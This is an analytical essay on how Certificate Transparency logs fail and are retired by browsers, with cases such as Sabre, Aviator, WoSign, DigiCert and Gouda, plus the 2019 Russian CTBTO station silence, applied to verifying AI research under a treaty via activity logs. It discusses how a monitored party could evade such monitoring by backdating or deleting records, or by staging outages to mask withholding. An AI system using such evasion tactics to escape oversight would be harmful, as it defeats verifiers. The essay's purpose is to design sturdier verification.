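A log can also miss its deadline without losing anything. Ayer (2024) reported in *Sabre 2025h1 MMD violation* on October 21, 2024, that a log belonging to the certificate authority Sectigo was running late. One entry was timestamped 11:51:50 UTC on October 20, and the checkpoint at which the log reached it was dated 15:48:44 UTC on October 21. The delay was 27 hours, 56 minutes and 54 seconds, against a limit of 24 hours.

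Ayer could make this case without a copy of the promise because Sabre had signed both dates. Under the 2013 specification, a log entry carries the timestamp of the corresponding promise, and the signature on the checkpoint covers the entry.

Joe DeBlasio of Chrome's Certificate Transparency team replied within minutes that SCT auditing and Chrome's routine compliance checks had found the delay too. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, stopped submitting certificates to reduce the load on the log. Sectigo blocked all submissions at about 17:10 UTC and reopened the log on the morning of October 23, after clearing the backlog. Sectigo had first learned of the problem from Ayer's email. It had been recording the relevant measurements but had no alert set up for them. The bottleneck seemed to be the log's database, and extra resources did not clearly fix it. By October 31 the delay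 was back to about 13.5 hours, and DeBlasio warned that the log could break its limit again within days.

Sabre got into trouble because it could keep signing promises while its queue grew. The same could happen at the invented site. Suppose its log receives 10,000 records a minute but can merge only 9,000. The queue grows by 1,000 a minute, so after nine hours 540,000 records are waiting and a new one waits an hour to be merged. The site starts to break its one-hour deadline only at that point. An operator that measured the delay would have had most of a working day to respond, so a treaty could reasonably require an alarm well before the limit.

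### From 24 hours to one minute

A log can fail in worse ways than including certificates late. Let's Encrypt's *Introducing Sunlight, a CT implementation built for scalability, ease of operation* (2024) reports several incidents and near misses in which a log stopped working before it had merged all the certificates it had promised to include. According to DeBlasio's *sunlight: specifying synchronous merging*, a proposal to change a log specification, logs often go down but usually recover fully if every promised certificate is already in the tree. Some logs that went down with promises outstanding lost certificates altogether, and others rebuilt their trees in a way that contradicted what they had already published. Browsers stop relying on such logs, and a replacement takes months to become usable everywhere.

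Sunlight, the log software that Let's Encrypt developed with Filippo Valsorda, avoids this by signing a promise only after the certificate is in the tree. Valsorda explains in *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* (2024) that the log collects submissions and merges them once a second. A submitter waits about 0.7 seconds on average and 1.5 at most. The original design accepted a day's delay so that websites would not have to wait hours, but they hardly wait at all when a log merges every second. Let's Encrypt reports in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) that a single server per log comfortably handled the intake of all its certificates, which make up most of those that browsers trust.

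With this design, an overloaded log also has an outage instead of breaking its promises. A log of the older kind can accept a certificate, sign the promise to merge it and fall further behind. A Sunlight log signs only after merging the certificate, so if it cannot merge one, the submission fails and the authority has to try another log. Valsorda accepts that running a log on one server instead of several will make it unavailable more often, because authorities can use other logs.

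Sunlight was the first of the "static" logs, which publish their contents as unchanging files of up to 256 entries each. Browser makers used the new type to shorten the deadline. DeBlasio (2024), in *Upcoming policy and log list schema changes to support static-ct-api logs*, announced that Chrome would consider only static logs with an MMD of 10 seconds or less.

Adit Sachde objected that this would raise costs for quieter logs. A log that receives 15 certificates a second has only 150 after 10 seconds, too few to fill a file. It would have to publish a partial file, which monitors would download and then replace with the full one. Sachde estimated that this would double the number of requests and use 50% more bandwidth. Since monitors tend to check logs at most once a minute, Sachde suggested a maximum delay of 60 seconds.

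DeBlasio replied that a short MMD limits how many entries can disappear if a log stops publishing. At Sachde's rate of 15 certificates a second, about 1.3 million promised certificates could be waiting to be published under a 24-hour limit, compared with 900 under a one-minute limit. DeBlasio said a minute would be acceptable if logs published full files as soon as they had them. DeBlasio also wanted a cap on outstanding entries but doubted that Chrome could enforce one.

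*Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2025) then set the limit at one minute. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* still uses that limit, and Apple applies the same limit to static logs. Luke Valenta, an engineer on the list, asked why it was not zero if these logs merge certificates before issuing promises. One answer was that a static log can assign a certificate its position and sign the promise before publishing the files. Even if a log publishes the files first, they take some time to reach readers around the world.

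A treaty should include DeBlasio's cap on outstanding entries. The invented site's one-hour deadline allows 600,000 records to be outstanding at once, and doubling the number of agents would raise that to 1.2 million. With a fixed cap of 600,000, the party would have to log faster as its research grew.

### The 2026 dispute over timestamps

Immediate inclusion raised a new question about proof. In May 2026, Ayer (2026), in *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature*, reported entries in a log awaiting approval by Chrome whose timestamps implied that it had missed its deadline. The operator answered that it had never sent anyone promises for those entries. Ayer argued that there was still a provable violation:

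1. Chrome's policy requires a log to include a certificate within the MMD if the log has issued a promise for it.
2. Under the 2013 specification, the timestamp in each entry is the timestamp of the corresponding promise.
3. A log that signs a checkpoint covering an entry therefore asserts that a promise with that timestamp exists.
4. The timestamps in this log show that an entry went in after its deadline.
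5. The signed checkpoint is therefore enough to prove the violation, and nobody has to produce the promise.

The evidence for the fourth step was the order of two neighboring entries. In a log with a one-minute MMD, for example, an entry stamped 12:00 might come just after one stamped 12:05. If the timestamps are right, the log added the 12:05 entry no earlier than 12:05 and the 12:00 entry after that, so the 12:00 entry was at least four minutes late. In the real log, the timestamp on entry 58,472,862 was earlier than the previous entry's by more than the MMD.

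Philippe Boneff of Google agreed that the order was suspicious but disputed the third step. A log of this kind signs a promise only after it has included the certificate. Its checkpoint shows that it can issue promises for everything the checkpoint covers, but Boneff did not think the timestamps showed the same. They suggested only that a request had reached the server long before the log processed it. If so, nobody held a promise while the entry was missing. Boneff asked whether Ayer had ever seen a checkpoint that covered the entry while the entry was unavailable. For such logs, Boneff would treat a promised entry that nobody can fetch as a failure to serve data, but would still be very careful about dropping the MMD.

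Ayer also argued that backdating would be harder to prove if Chrome insisted on seeing promises. Chrome limits the damage from some untrustworthy authorities by rejecting any of their certificates whose earliest promise is dated after a cutoff. A log that colluded with such an authority could backdate the promise to get around the cutoff. At present, anyone reading the log can spot an entry backdated by more than the MMD. If only the promise itself counted as proof, investigators would probably never obtain the backdated one, because the log could give ordinary submitters a different promise.

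Ayer has the stronger case on the text. Laurie and colleagues define a promise's timestamp as the current time, which is hard to reconcile with a log that stamps a request on arrival and signs the promise minutes later. Signed timestamps are also very weak evidence if the operator can explain them away. Boneff is more persuasive on the harm. A certificate with no promise is useless in a browser, so an attacker could not have used this one before the log signed the promise. Ayer also thought the delay was too short to justify refusing the log.

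An AI treaty could not rely on Boneff's distinction in the same way, because an experiment uses chips and produces results whether or not the log has signed a receipt for it. If the record waits in a queue for three hours, the verifier goes without it for that time. A treaty should therefore define the timestamp as the time of the event and count the deadline from then. The distinction would matter for a treaty only if agents had to wait for a receipt before acting.

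### Who could hold a research site's receipts

Ayer's method also assumes that the timestamps have not been falsified. In Certificate Transparency, a log operator could not hide a delay simply by writing a later time in the entry, because the promise inside the certificate contains the original time and thousands of visitors may have seen it. The operator also could not put a later time on the promise from the start, since browsers must reject promises dated in the future. But if a research site's receipts never leave the site, nobody outside can contradict a false time, and the state can delete a record and its receipt together.

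The verifier is the most obvious outside party to hold the receipts. A day's receipts from the invented site total about 2.2 gigabytes, which is easy to send and store. They could contain hashes instead of contents, though a rival would still learn the pace of the research from them. To prevent backdating, the verifier would reject any receipt that arrived more than a few seconds after its timestamp.

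If the parties did not want rivals to see their traffic, neutral custodians could hold the receipts and release them only in a dispute. The custodians could also keep just a random sample. A custodian that kept 1% of the receipts would store about 22 megabytes a day. If a party later dropped one record, the custodian would have a 1% chance of holding its receipt. If the party dropped all 500 records of a large experiment, the custodian would have about a 99% chance of holding at least one of the receipts. This works only if the party cannot tell which receipts the custodian has kept. Chrome's sampling likewise requires that attackers cannot tell which users send reports.

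Neither arrangement helps with an experiment for which the party never issues a receipt. Browsers solve this problem for certificates by refusing to connect without a promise. The nearest equivalent at a research site would be a system that controls something the agents need, such as the one that assigns chips to jobs. It would release the 64 chips for an experiment only after it had a receipt, and it would send the verifier a copy. A cloud company could do this for a laboratory that rents its chips, but the company may answer to the same government as the laboratory. The alternative is a device that both sides have inspected, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn that a capable state could probably get around such hardware for now.

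With a gatekeeper in place, the site could adopt Sunlight's rule and let no job start until its record was in the tree. This would slow normal work only slightly. An agent that writes one record a minute and waits 0.7 seconds for each would lose a little over 1% of its time. A log failure would be much more disruptive than in Certificate Transparency, because an authority there can use another log, while a research site with a single log would have to stop work.

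The closest precedent for a party that logs its own actions is a proposed new kind of certificate. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2025) would have each certificate authority keep a log of everything it issues. Outside parties would check the log and add their signatures to the authority's, and some could keep full copies. The certificate would consist of these signatures and an inclusion proof, giving the browser evidence that the entry is already in the log. The proposal is partly meant to save space. A later draft, IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), calculates that with signatures designed to resist quantum computers, two ordinary promises and the authority's signature would add at least 7,260 bytes.

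The draft shows that self-logging can work when the product is useless without the log. But a research result, such as a better training algorithm, works equally well whether or not a verifier has seen a record of it. A treaty can make agents depend on logging only where they need something an outsider controls, such as chips, a network connection or permission to release a model.

If nobody outside holds the receipts, the verifier can still check the invented treaty's ten-minute deadline for checkpoints, because it knows when the next one is due. The one-hour deadline for including records would be useful only as a check on maintenance. It would catch a case like Sabre's, in which the software stamps its entries truthfully and the operator has lost control of the queue, but not a party that writes false times or leaves records out.

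## How browsers disqualify failing certificate logs

Proof that a log missed its deadline has no effect until a browser maker acts on it. Browser makers keep lists of the logs whose promises they accept, and their main penalty for a failing log is to stop relying on it for new certificates.

### What happens when Chrome retires a log

Chrome puts every log whose operator applies for inclusion into one of six states:

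| State | Meaning | Do the log's promises count? |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Chrome is still testing the log | No |
| Qualified | The log has passed and is on Chrome's list, but older copies of the browser may not know it yet | Yes |
| Usable | Every copy of Chrome that checks for promises recognizes the log | Yes |
| ReadOnly | The operator has asked to stop taking certificates but keeps the log running | Yes |
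| Retired | Chrome no longer relies on the log for new certificates | Only those dated before retirement, and only alongside one from a log in good standing |
| Rejected | The log failed its test period, or all its certificates have expired | No |

Browsers penalize a misbehaving log by retiring it, which hardly affects certificates already in use. Chrome's certificate policy requires at least one of a certificate's two or three promises to come from a log that is in good standing when the browser checks. The others may come from retired logs. Suppose a bank's certificate carries promises from logs A and B, and Chrome retires A. The certificate still works, because A's promise counts toward the required number and B is in good standing. If Chrome later retires B too, the browser rejects the certificate and the bank needs a new one.

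This lets browsers retire a log that failed through nobody's fault. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes how a single bit flipped in the Yeti 2022 log, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray. The log had already signed a checkpoint built on the damaged hash. The operator could not produce a certificate to match that hash, and a corrected checkpoint would have contradicted the signed one. The log could not be repaired, but websites and their visitors noticed nothing. Seven logs had failed before it, also without affecting users.

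Chrome does not use rejection as a harsher punishment than retirement. In May 2020 attackers broke into the servers of a DigiCert log and may have obtained its signing key, which would have let them forge promises. *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (O'Brien, 2020) announced that Chrome would retire the log. Rejecting it would have made millions of certificates fail. Promises dated up to May 4 kept their partial value, although the break-in had happened about a day before that cutoff. When a reader asked about that day, O'Brien replied that an earlier cutoff would not have protected users any better and would have been unfair to authorities and websites that had followed the rules.

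A treaty verifier would have to be stricter than Chrome about the date. Chrome can accept a day of doubtful promises from a compromised log because every certificate also needs a promise from a healthy log. A verifier whose only evidence is the compromised log would have to doubt everything the log signed after the break-in.

### How Chrome measures availability

Chrome and Apple both require a log to be available 99% of the time. *Announcing new availability monitoring and requirements for logs trusted by Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2023) explained that Chrome used to test this only by requesting the latest checkpoint, so a log could score perfectly while failing to serve any certificates. *New availability requirements for logs trusted by Chrome coming into effect* (Ibarra Lopez, 2023) announced that, starting March 31, 2024, Chrome would extend the test to all but one of a log's endpoints,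 the addresses where it answers particular kinds of request.

Chrome's monitors send requests to each endpoint and calculate the share that succeeded over the previous 90 days. A log's score is that of its worst endpoint. If a log serves every checkpoint but fails 3% of requests for certificates, it scores 97%. A continuous outage of 21.6 hours takes up 1% of the 90 days.

*Concluding the Aviator Discussion* (Sleevi, 2016) gives two reasons for limiting downtime. Chrome wanted competent operators, and operators could use downtime to hide mistakes. The second reason applies directly to a treaty. The worst-endpoint rule would also be useful in a treaty, because it would catch a party that published every checkpoint on time but often failed to hand over records that were due.

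A bad day lowers a 90-day average for three months, even if the operator fixes the problem within hours. In March 2026, after operators complained that they could learn little about recent performance from the averages, Chrome began publishing 24-hour figures as well (DeBlasio 2026, *Additional log compliance monitoring data available*).

Apple's terms are similar. Apple itself measures whether a log meets the 99% uptime requirement, can retire a log at its own discretion, and continues to give partial credit to promises made before retirement. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, recognizes the logs on Chrome's list, so Chrome's decisions also affect Firefox users (Wilson, 2025, *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*).

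### Why Chrome treats accidents as severely as attacks

Chrome says that because its monitors cannot tell intentional from accidental non-compliance, it treats serious or sustained violations as the worst kind and retires the log. O'Brien adds that Chrome responds the same way to nearly every kind of incident, and can do so because certificates carry several promises.

Google's log policy gives Chrome more discretion than this suggests. The Chrome team reviews all available information about a violation, including the operator's response, and may remove a log at any time and for any reason. On October 3, 2025, DeBlasio announced new policy text on how the team assesses the severity of incidents and how it is likely to respond (*Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy*, 2025). The changes took effect immediately but applied only to future incidents.

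*How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025), a talk that month by a member of the Chrome team, summed up the demands on operators as 99% availability, 100% correctness and "101% communication". Correctness includes meeting the maximum merge delay. When an incident comes in, an engineer on rotation checks the log, then checks whether Chrome's own monitoring could be at fault. The team may contact the operator, and a public discussion follows. Before retiring a log, the team checks what removing it would break.

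### Twenty-three failures in ten years

Andrew Ayer, whose monitor caught Sabre's late entries, has counted the failures since 2016. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, lists 23, of which 16 were fatal to the log:

| Failure | Number | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Promised certificates never included | 6 | 6 |
| Maximum merge delay missed | 5 | 0 |
| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 |
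| Inconsistent checkpoints | 4 | 4 |
| Data loss | 1 | 1 |
| Inconsistent entry | 1 | 1 |
| Private key compromised | 1 | 1 |

No log survived losing a promised certificate or contradicting itself, while all five that were merely late survived. Long outages could go either way.

Most of the causes were ordinary engineering problems. Six failures came from the older log design, in which a log promises to add a certificate and merges it later. Another six came from keeping the log in a general-purpose database, which is hard to repair after a crash. In 2023 a slow database recovery put three logs out of action for weeks. Four failures have no known cause, though Ayer suspects the older design. Two came from configuration mistakes, such as reusing a live log's key for a test log, and two from cosmic rays. Manual administration, an operator's lack of resources and a security breach caused one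 failure each.

Ayer recommends that logs adopt Sunlight's rule of merging before promising, keep their data in plain files, and use software that detects configuration mistakes. This would have prevented between 12 and 18 of the failures. The range fits the list of causes, since promising too early and unsuitable databases account for 12 failures, and the four unexplained failures and two configuration mistakes bring the total to 18. Requiring this design from the start of a treaty should lead to fewer accidental failures, and the remaining gaps would deserve closer attention.

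Ayer's figures suggest how often well-meaning operators fail, but not how Chrome's rules would work against an operator with a strong motive to cheat. No failure with a known cause involved an operator deliberately hiding something. A log operator usually records other companies' certificates and has little reason to lose one, whereas a monitored party would be recording its own research.

### Google's Aviator log, 2016

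Chrome's tolerance of lateness began with a failure at Google itself. In October 2016, a few customers sent Google's Aviator log an unusually large number of certificates over six hours. *Google Aviator incident under investigation* (Hadfield, 2016) reports that the log's protection against flooding did not start when expected. The merge delay, normally about 1.5 hours, rose to 26.2 hours, exceeding the 24-hour limit. While trying to clear the backlog, Google's engineers closed the log to some submissions for almost five hours without announcing it.

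Ryan Sleevi of the Chrome team asked the policy mailing list whether to remove the Aviator log. He pointed out that Aviator had eventually included everything, so it could have hidden a false certificate for only 2.2 hours longer than the rules allowed. Tom Ritter, another participant, suggested giving a log two or three chances if it added certificates late, but only one if it left them out until somebody noticed.

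Ben Laurie, who co-wrote the original specification, objected that nobody could comply with the policy. An operator flooded with valid certificates must either fall behind or turn some away, and Laurie regarded both as violations. Sleevi answered that turning certificates away counts as downtime, which the policy allows up to 1% of the time. Sunlight was later designed to turn certificates away rather than fall behind.

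Chrome decided not to disqualify Aviator. Sleevi noted that Chrome had also spared logs run by Venafi, DigiCert and Symantec after comparable or repeated incidents, and argued that zero tolerance would make running a log too risky. But some people would suspect favoritism, so Google's log team agreed that Aviator would stop accepting certificates. Under the timetable in Paul (2016), Aviator would close to submissions on November 29, keep signing checkpoints for another 24 hours until every outstanding promise had come due, and then publish a final checkpoint. If any promised certificate was missing, Chrome would disqualify the log immediately.

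Google therefore closed its own log, although the Chrome team had found no need for a punishment. The log team gave up more than the rules required because the team judging the lapse worked for the same company. A treaty would raise the same suspicion of bias whenever a government judged a lapse by its own laboratory or an ally's. The closure procedure is also worth copying for any research site that leaves the treaty's monitoring. The site would first stop new work, then keep its log open until every record is due.

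### WoSign's missing certificates, 2017

Fourteen months after the Aviator incident, Chrome had to deal with a log that had left certificates out. On December 15, 2017, Edgecombe (2017) reported in *WoSign log failure to incorporate entry within the MMD* that a certificate was missing from the log run by the Chinese company WoSign, even though it had a valid promise from that log dated September 21, 2016. An unknown person had sent the certificate to Graham Edgecombe's monitor. The monitor also kept a full copy of the log, so Edgecombe could rule out a faulty search tool.

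Ayer then checked every promise embedded in the certificates that public logs held, and found 18 that WoSign had broken, including the one Edgecombe had reported. This was possible because authorities had sent the same certificates to other logs, and those copies still carried the WoSign log's signature even though that log had lost its entries.

The operator, by then called WoTrus, said the cause was either a stolen signing key or a software failure. It said it had checked its servers and ruled out theft. It therefore blamed the program that stored new entries and installed a newer version, though it admitted it had no direct proof.

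Sleevi asked how WoTrus could rule out a stolen key if it had no system records from the time. Kane York, another reader, noticed that most of the missing certificates dated from December 2016 and January 2017, while Edgecombe's was from September. A software fault would normally have caused losses in between. York also doubted that the update had fixed anything.

In January 2018 Chrome announced that it would disqualify the log (the older term for retiring it). *Upcoming CT Log Removal* (O'Brien, 2018) cited the 18 violations and WoTrus's explanation, which neither established what had gone wrong nor gave enough assurance that it would not happen again. It is unclear whether a better explanation would have saved the log. WoTrus may well have been telling the truth, but it had not kept the evidence to show it. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring each party to preserve, on separate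 equipment from the activity log, the system records needed to investigate a failure.

### DigiCert's overloaded logs, March 2025

DigiCert gave a much fuller explanation in 2025 and lost its logs anyway. Three of them, Nessie2025, Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1, began to struggle in March as submissions surged. At one kind of submission endpoint, requests tripled at Nessie and rose twelvefold at Wyvern. Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, published a timeline, which runs roughly as follows:

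- March 3: The first performance problems appear. No alarm sounds, because the thresholds are too high.
- March 17: Google emails DigiCert about missed merge delays.
- March 18: The email reaches the responsible engineers 19 hours later. That evening they report no major problem.
- March 19 to 26: Wyvern and Sphinx crash repeatedly. Staff restart them and add disk capacity, and the crashes return.
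- March 27: Chrome asks DigiCert to stop accepting certificates at Wyvern and Sphinx, because its audits keep finding broken promises. Nessie's database errors become constant.
- March 31: DigiCert acts on the Nessie alerts, some of which had been arriving since March 20.

Nessie's disks had half the capacity they needed. Its alerts came with no instructions, and the staff who received them did not know the log software. Blevins blamed the delay on alert fatigue, gaps in training and unclear ownership. By the end, the logs had exceeded their maximum merge delays by several days.

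Chrome retired all three logs. *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2025) explained that Wyvern and Sphinx had stopped taking certificates and were responding normally again, but audits still found many certificates that they had promised to include but had not. A day later, *Retiring DigiCert Nessie2025 in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2025) announced that Nessie had dropped submissions altogether and so "must be Retired".

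These retirements seem to conflict with Ayer's finding that no missed merge delay was fatal to a log. Nessie's retirement is easy to explain, since the log lost promised certificates. Wyvern and Sphinx were days late, but Ayer probably lists their failure as an outage. The list includes a 2025 outage of several days that affected two logs, although Ayer does not name them.

If so, the count makes lateness look safer than it is. When Chrome retired Wyvern and Sphinx, nobody outside DigiCert could tell whether the missing certificates were late or lost. At Aviator and Sabre, the certificates were already in the logs and the length of the delay was known. Chrome seems to tolerate delays that have ended or are clearly about to end. A treaty verifier waiting for overdue records would face the same uncertainty about whether they were late or lost, so it would need a date after which it treated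 them as lost.

Devon O'Brien thanked DigiCert for the detailed reports but called several of the failures preventable. O'Brien advised operators to stop accepting certificates as soon as a violation occurs or looks likely, because a temporary refusal does much less harm than a broken promise. DigiCert replied that this advice was new to it. For ten days after Google's first email, the Wyvern and Sphinx logs had kept accepting certificates whenever they were running.

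DigiCert also warned about a fourth log, Yeti2025, which held 1.25 billion entries although the company had tested its software only up to a billion. DigiCert recommended closing the log. DeBlasio agreed but wanted to wait, ideally until July 1. DigiCert had no other log for certificates expiring in the first half of the year, and approving a replacement takes about 100 days. *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) reports that in July the log hit errors it could not recover from, and that Chrome retired it.

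### IPng's Gouda log, March 2026

A year later, Chrome kept a log that had fallen below the 99% limit. IPng, a small network operator, runs this log, called Gouda, on Sunlight. Chrome warned that Gouda's submission endpoint was just under 99%. On March 12, van Pelt told the mailing list that IPng had not yet found the root cause and described what it would try next (*Gouda Availability*, 2026).

Some clients were copying huge numbers of certificates into Gouda from other logs. When Pim van Pelt limited the traffic from two networks, submissions fell from about 400 a second to 45, and the errors mostly disappeared. On March 17 van Pelt asked why Chrome's availability figure for Gouda was still 98.89%. DeBlasio explained that it would stay there until the bad period was more than 90 days old. Chrome had measured perfect availability since March 6 and considered the incident resolved.

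The shortfall equaled about 24 hours of complete failure in 90 days, 2.4 hours more than the limit allows. Because Gouda runs on Sunlight, the overload made it refuse submissions rather than break promises to publish certificates.

Van Pelt's openness probably helped, although the copying may not have been the whole cause. Chrome's monitors had seen Gouda recover six days before van Pelt limited the copying. WoTrus was also unsure of its explanation, but the two cases differed because Gouda had lost nothing and Chrome could confirm the recovery itself. DigiCert's experience with Nessie also suggests that a frank account can earn an operator time to fix an outage or a backlog, but does not make up for lost records.

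Gouda's reported uptime also depended on how it was measured. Chrome reported 98.89%, the figure for the log's worst endpoint, while the network company Cloudflare, which also monitors logs, reported an average of 100%. If a treaty required 99% uptime without specifying whose monitors count and what they test, a party and its verifier could both report honestly and still disagree about whether there had been a breach.

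### Why a treaty cannot retire a state

Chrome can treat an accident like an attack because the penalty is mild. If it retires an honest log by mistake, the operator loses an investment and certificate authorities send their certificates to other logs. During the Aviator debate, Sleevi said that removing a log should not be a significant event, since logs were meant to come and go. Ritter replied that it is a big deal for the operator, but neither suggested that it would endanger the system.

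Chrome is more cautious about removing a log that is hard to replace. In 2017 it removed the PuChuangSiDa log for poor uptime. Sleevi (2017), in *Upcoming Log Removal*, expected no harm, noting that the log contained only two publicly trusted certificates. But DigiCert could not replace Yeti2025 in time, so the Chrome team preferred to wait and accept the risk of a failure.

If the verifier of an AI research treaty stopped relying on the hypothetical site's log, the site's 240,000 agent-hours a day would go unrecorded, and the verifier could not get a record of the same research from another state. A party with something to hide would welcome that. Disqualification would hurt the party only if it led to some other penalty, such as sanctions or losing the right to operate the site.

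A mistaken accusation would also do far more harm under a treaty. A flipped bit ended the Yeti 2022 log, and nobody had to decide who was to blame. If the same fault at a research site automatically counted as cheating, it could end an agreement between two governments. The parties to a treaty therefore need to investigate causes in a way that Chrome does not.

The treaty can't replace a state, but part of Chrome's approach would still work if the logs were replaceable. Each site could send every record to two logs run by different operators. If one log lost its data, the verifier could retire it and rely on the other while the party set up a replacement. If each log were down 1% of the time and their failures were unrelated, both would be down for about 13 minutes in 90 days.

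Log failures are often related, however. DigiCert's three logs ran on two sets of software, but they failed in the same month because one surge in submissions hit them all and the same company missed the warnings. Chrome requires promises from at least two operators for this reason. A treaty would likewise need at least one log outside the monitored party's control, though a second log protects only the records that the party sends.

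## Telling a real outage from deliberate withholding

In August 2019, five Russian stations that check the air for traces of nuclear tests stopped sending data within days of an explosion at a Russian weapons site. Russia blamed technical trouble, but many foreign experts thought it had withheld the data on purpose. Chrome can retire a failing log without deciding whether the failure was deliberate, but a treaty verifier would have to judge which explanation was more likely, usually without proof.

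### The Russian stations and the Nyonoksa explosion

The stations belong to a worldwide network run by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna. Some stations in the network record vibrations or sound, while the radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases, which can show whether an explosion was nuclear. *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019) reports that the CTBTO pays for the stations in Russia but the Russian Defense Ministry runs them. The country under observation therefore controls the equipment, as a laboratory would if it kept its own activity log.

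The explosion happened on August 8 near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea coast, and killed five nuclear scientists. In October, a US official said the cause was a nuclear-powered cruise missile that a crew was recovering from the seabed. Krzyzaniak (2019) gives the date each station stopped sending data. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, published a simulation of where the wind would have carried any particles, and the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)* lists the arrival times.

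| Station | Stopped sending | Simulated arrival of the particles |
|---|---|---|
| Dubna | August 10 | August 10, 12:00 UTC |
| Kirov | August 10 | August 11, 12:00 UTC |
| Zalesovo | August 13 | August 13, 18:00 UTC |
| Bilibino | August 13 | Outside the map; perhaps August 15 to 18 |
| Peleduy | August 13 | No estimate |
| Ussuriysk and Kamchatka | Kept sending | Not near the particles' path |

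Accounts differ on which stations went silent. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* counts four and leaves out Bilibino. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) supports a count of five, since only two of the seven stations were sending data by August 13.

Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues", according to Reuters' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019). On August 20 Zerbo announced that Peleduy and Bilibino were working again and were sending the data for the days they had missed. He praised the Russian operators for their "excellent cooperation". The same day, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that sending the data was voluntary and that the accident was no business of the CTBTO.

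Ryabkov had a legal point, because the test-ban treaty was not in force in 2019 and the network was operating provisionally. The treaty still needs nine ratifications to enter into force, and its procedures for disputed claims cannot be used until then (CTBTO, 2026). Ryabkov's statement is consistent with the technical explanation, since a network can fail whether or not its owner has a duty to run it. But a government that was only waiting for a repair had little reason to mention its right not to send the data. An AI treaty could remove this defense by making delivery of the log binding from the first day of monitoring.

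Anne Pellegrino, a nonproliferation researcher, told Bushuev and Lasica that the stations had probably kept recording without sending the results. If the backfill is complete, it rules out a dead detector or a station without power, since neither could have recorded the missing readings. But it fits a broken connection and an order to withhold the data equally well.

Russia had a motive to withhold the data. The mix of radioactive isotopes in the air can reveal what kind of device released them, and according to Meduza, the stations are sensitive enough to help scientists model a particular device. The CTBTO shares the data with all the treaty's signatories, including the United States. But the accident was not a nuclear test, so if Russia withheld the data, it was hiding something the test ban did not forbid.

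### Could five stations fail by coincidence?

Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, calculated the odds that five stations would independently stop sending data within days of each other. According to Pollack (2019), in *Guest Post*, he found that this was extraordinarily unlikely, and even less likely to happen just after a radiological accident nearby.

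An example with invented numbers shows why such odds are so long. Suppose each of the seven stations breaks down about twice a year, or a 1 in 26 chance in any given week. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance that at least five stations fail in a given week is about 1 in 600,000.

The argument assumes that stations fail independently, which is reasonable for the faults that usually stop them. *Key factors that improved Data Availability at IMS RN stations* (Hamani, Johannsen and colleagues) lists unstable power, heat, humidity, and detectors damaged in shipping. CTBTO (2015) adds lightning. These faults are mostly local, and a storm at Dubna would not affect Zalesovo, in Siberia. William Tobey, a former US nuclear security official, similarly told AP that a power cut can knock out one site but is a less likely explanation when several go down.

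But one ministry ran all the stations, and they may have shared equipment or network links. If a shared fault silenced five or more of them only once a century, the chance of it in any given week would be about 1 in 5,200, more than 100 times the chance of five separate breakdowns. The calculation therefore gives good grounds for rejecting five unrelated failures. But "communication and network issues" could easily mean one shared failure, so the remaining question is whether the cause was a shared fault or a deliberate shutdown.

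The timing and location of the stoppages help distinguish an outage from withholding. A shared fault would normally stop the stations together, but they stopped in two groups three days apart. Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo each stopped reporting on the day the particles were due or the day before. The two stations that kept reporting were both away from the particles' path. If two of the seven stations had been chosen at random to keep reporting, the probability of choosing that pair would have been 1 in 21. A fault that affected western Russia and Siberia but spared the Far East would not explain the pattern, because Bilibino is in the Far East and also stopped reporting.

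The case for deliberate withholding is weaker for Bilibino and Peleduy. It is unclear whether the particles would have reached either station, and both were back online within about a week, while Dubna and Kirov were still disconnected. Peleduy's gap may also have an innocent explanation. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) lists it among the stations that replaced aging equipment and then passed a new technical check, and this work could have interrupted the data if it took place in August. Deliberate withholding is the best explanation for the three stations in the particles' path, but nobody outside Russia has proved it.

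### How reliability makes silence informative

A verifier can make this reasoning explicit with Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability with new evidence. Suppose the verifier of the invented research site thinks there is a 5% chance that the party is cheating. A cheater has a 50% chance of going silent in a given week, and an honest party has two outages a year.

Imagine 10,000 parties that fit this description:

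1. 500 of them are cheating, and 250 of those go silent this week.
2. The other 9,500 are honest. With two outages a year, about 365 of them also go silent this week.
3. Of the 615 silent parties, 250 are cheating, which is about 41%.

Now suppose that each honest party has only one outage every five years. About 37 of them go silent this week instead of 365, so the 250 cheaters make up about 87% of the silent parties. Silence is now much stronger evidence of cheating, even though the cheaters behave as before, because fewer honest parties go silent.

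| Honest outages | Chance of cheating after a silent week, starting from 5% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten a year | 12% | 3% |
| Two a year | 41% | 12% |
| One in five years | 87% | 57% |

These numbers give a party that plans to cheat a reason to run an unreliable log. It could stage harmless outages for a year or two and let the verifier inspect everything afterwards. When it later staged an outage to hide a violation, it would already have a record of ten a year. A treaty can make this strategy less effective by treating frequent outages as a problem in themselves, even when each has a good explanation.

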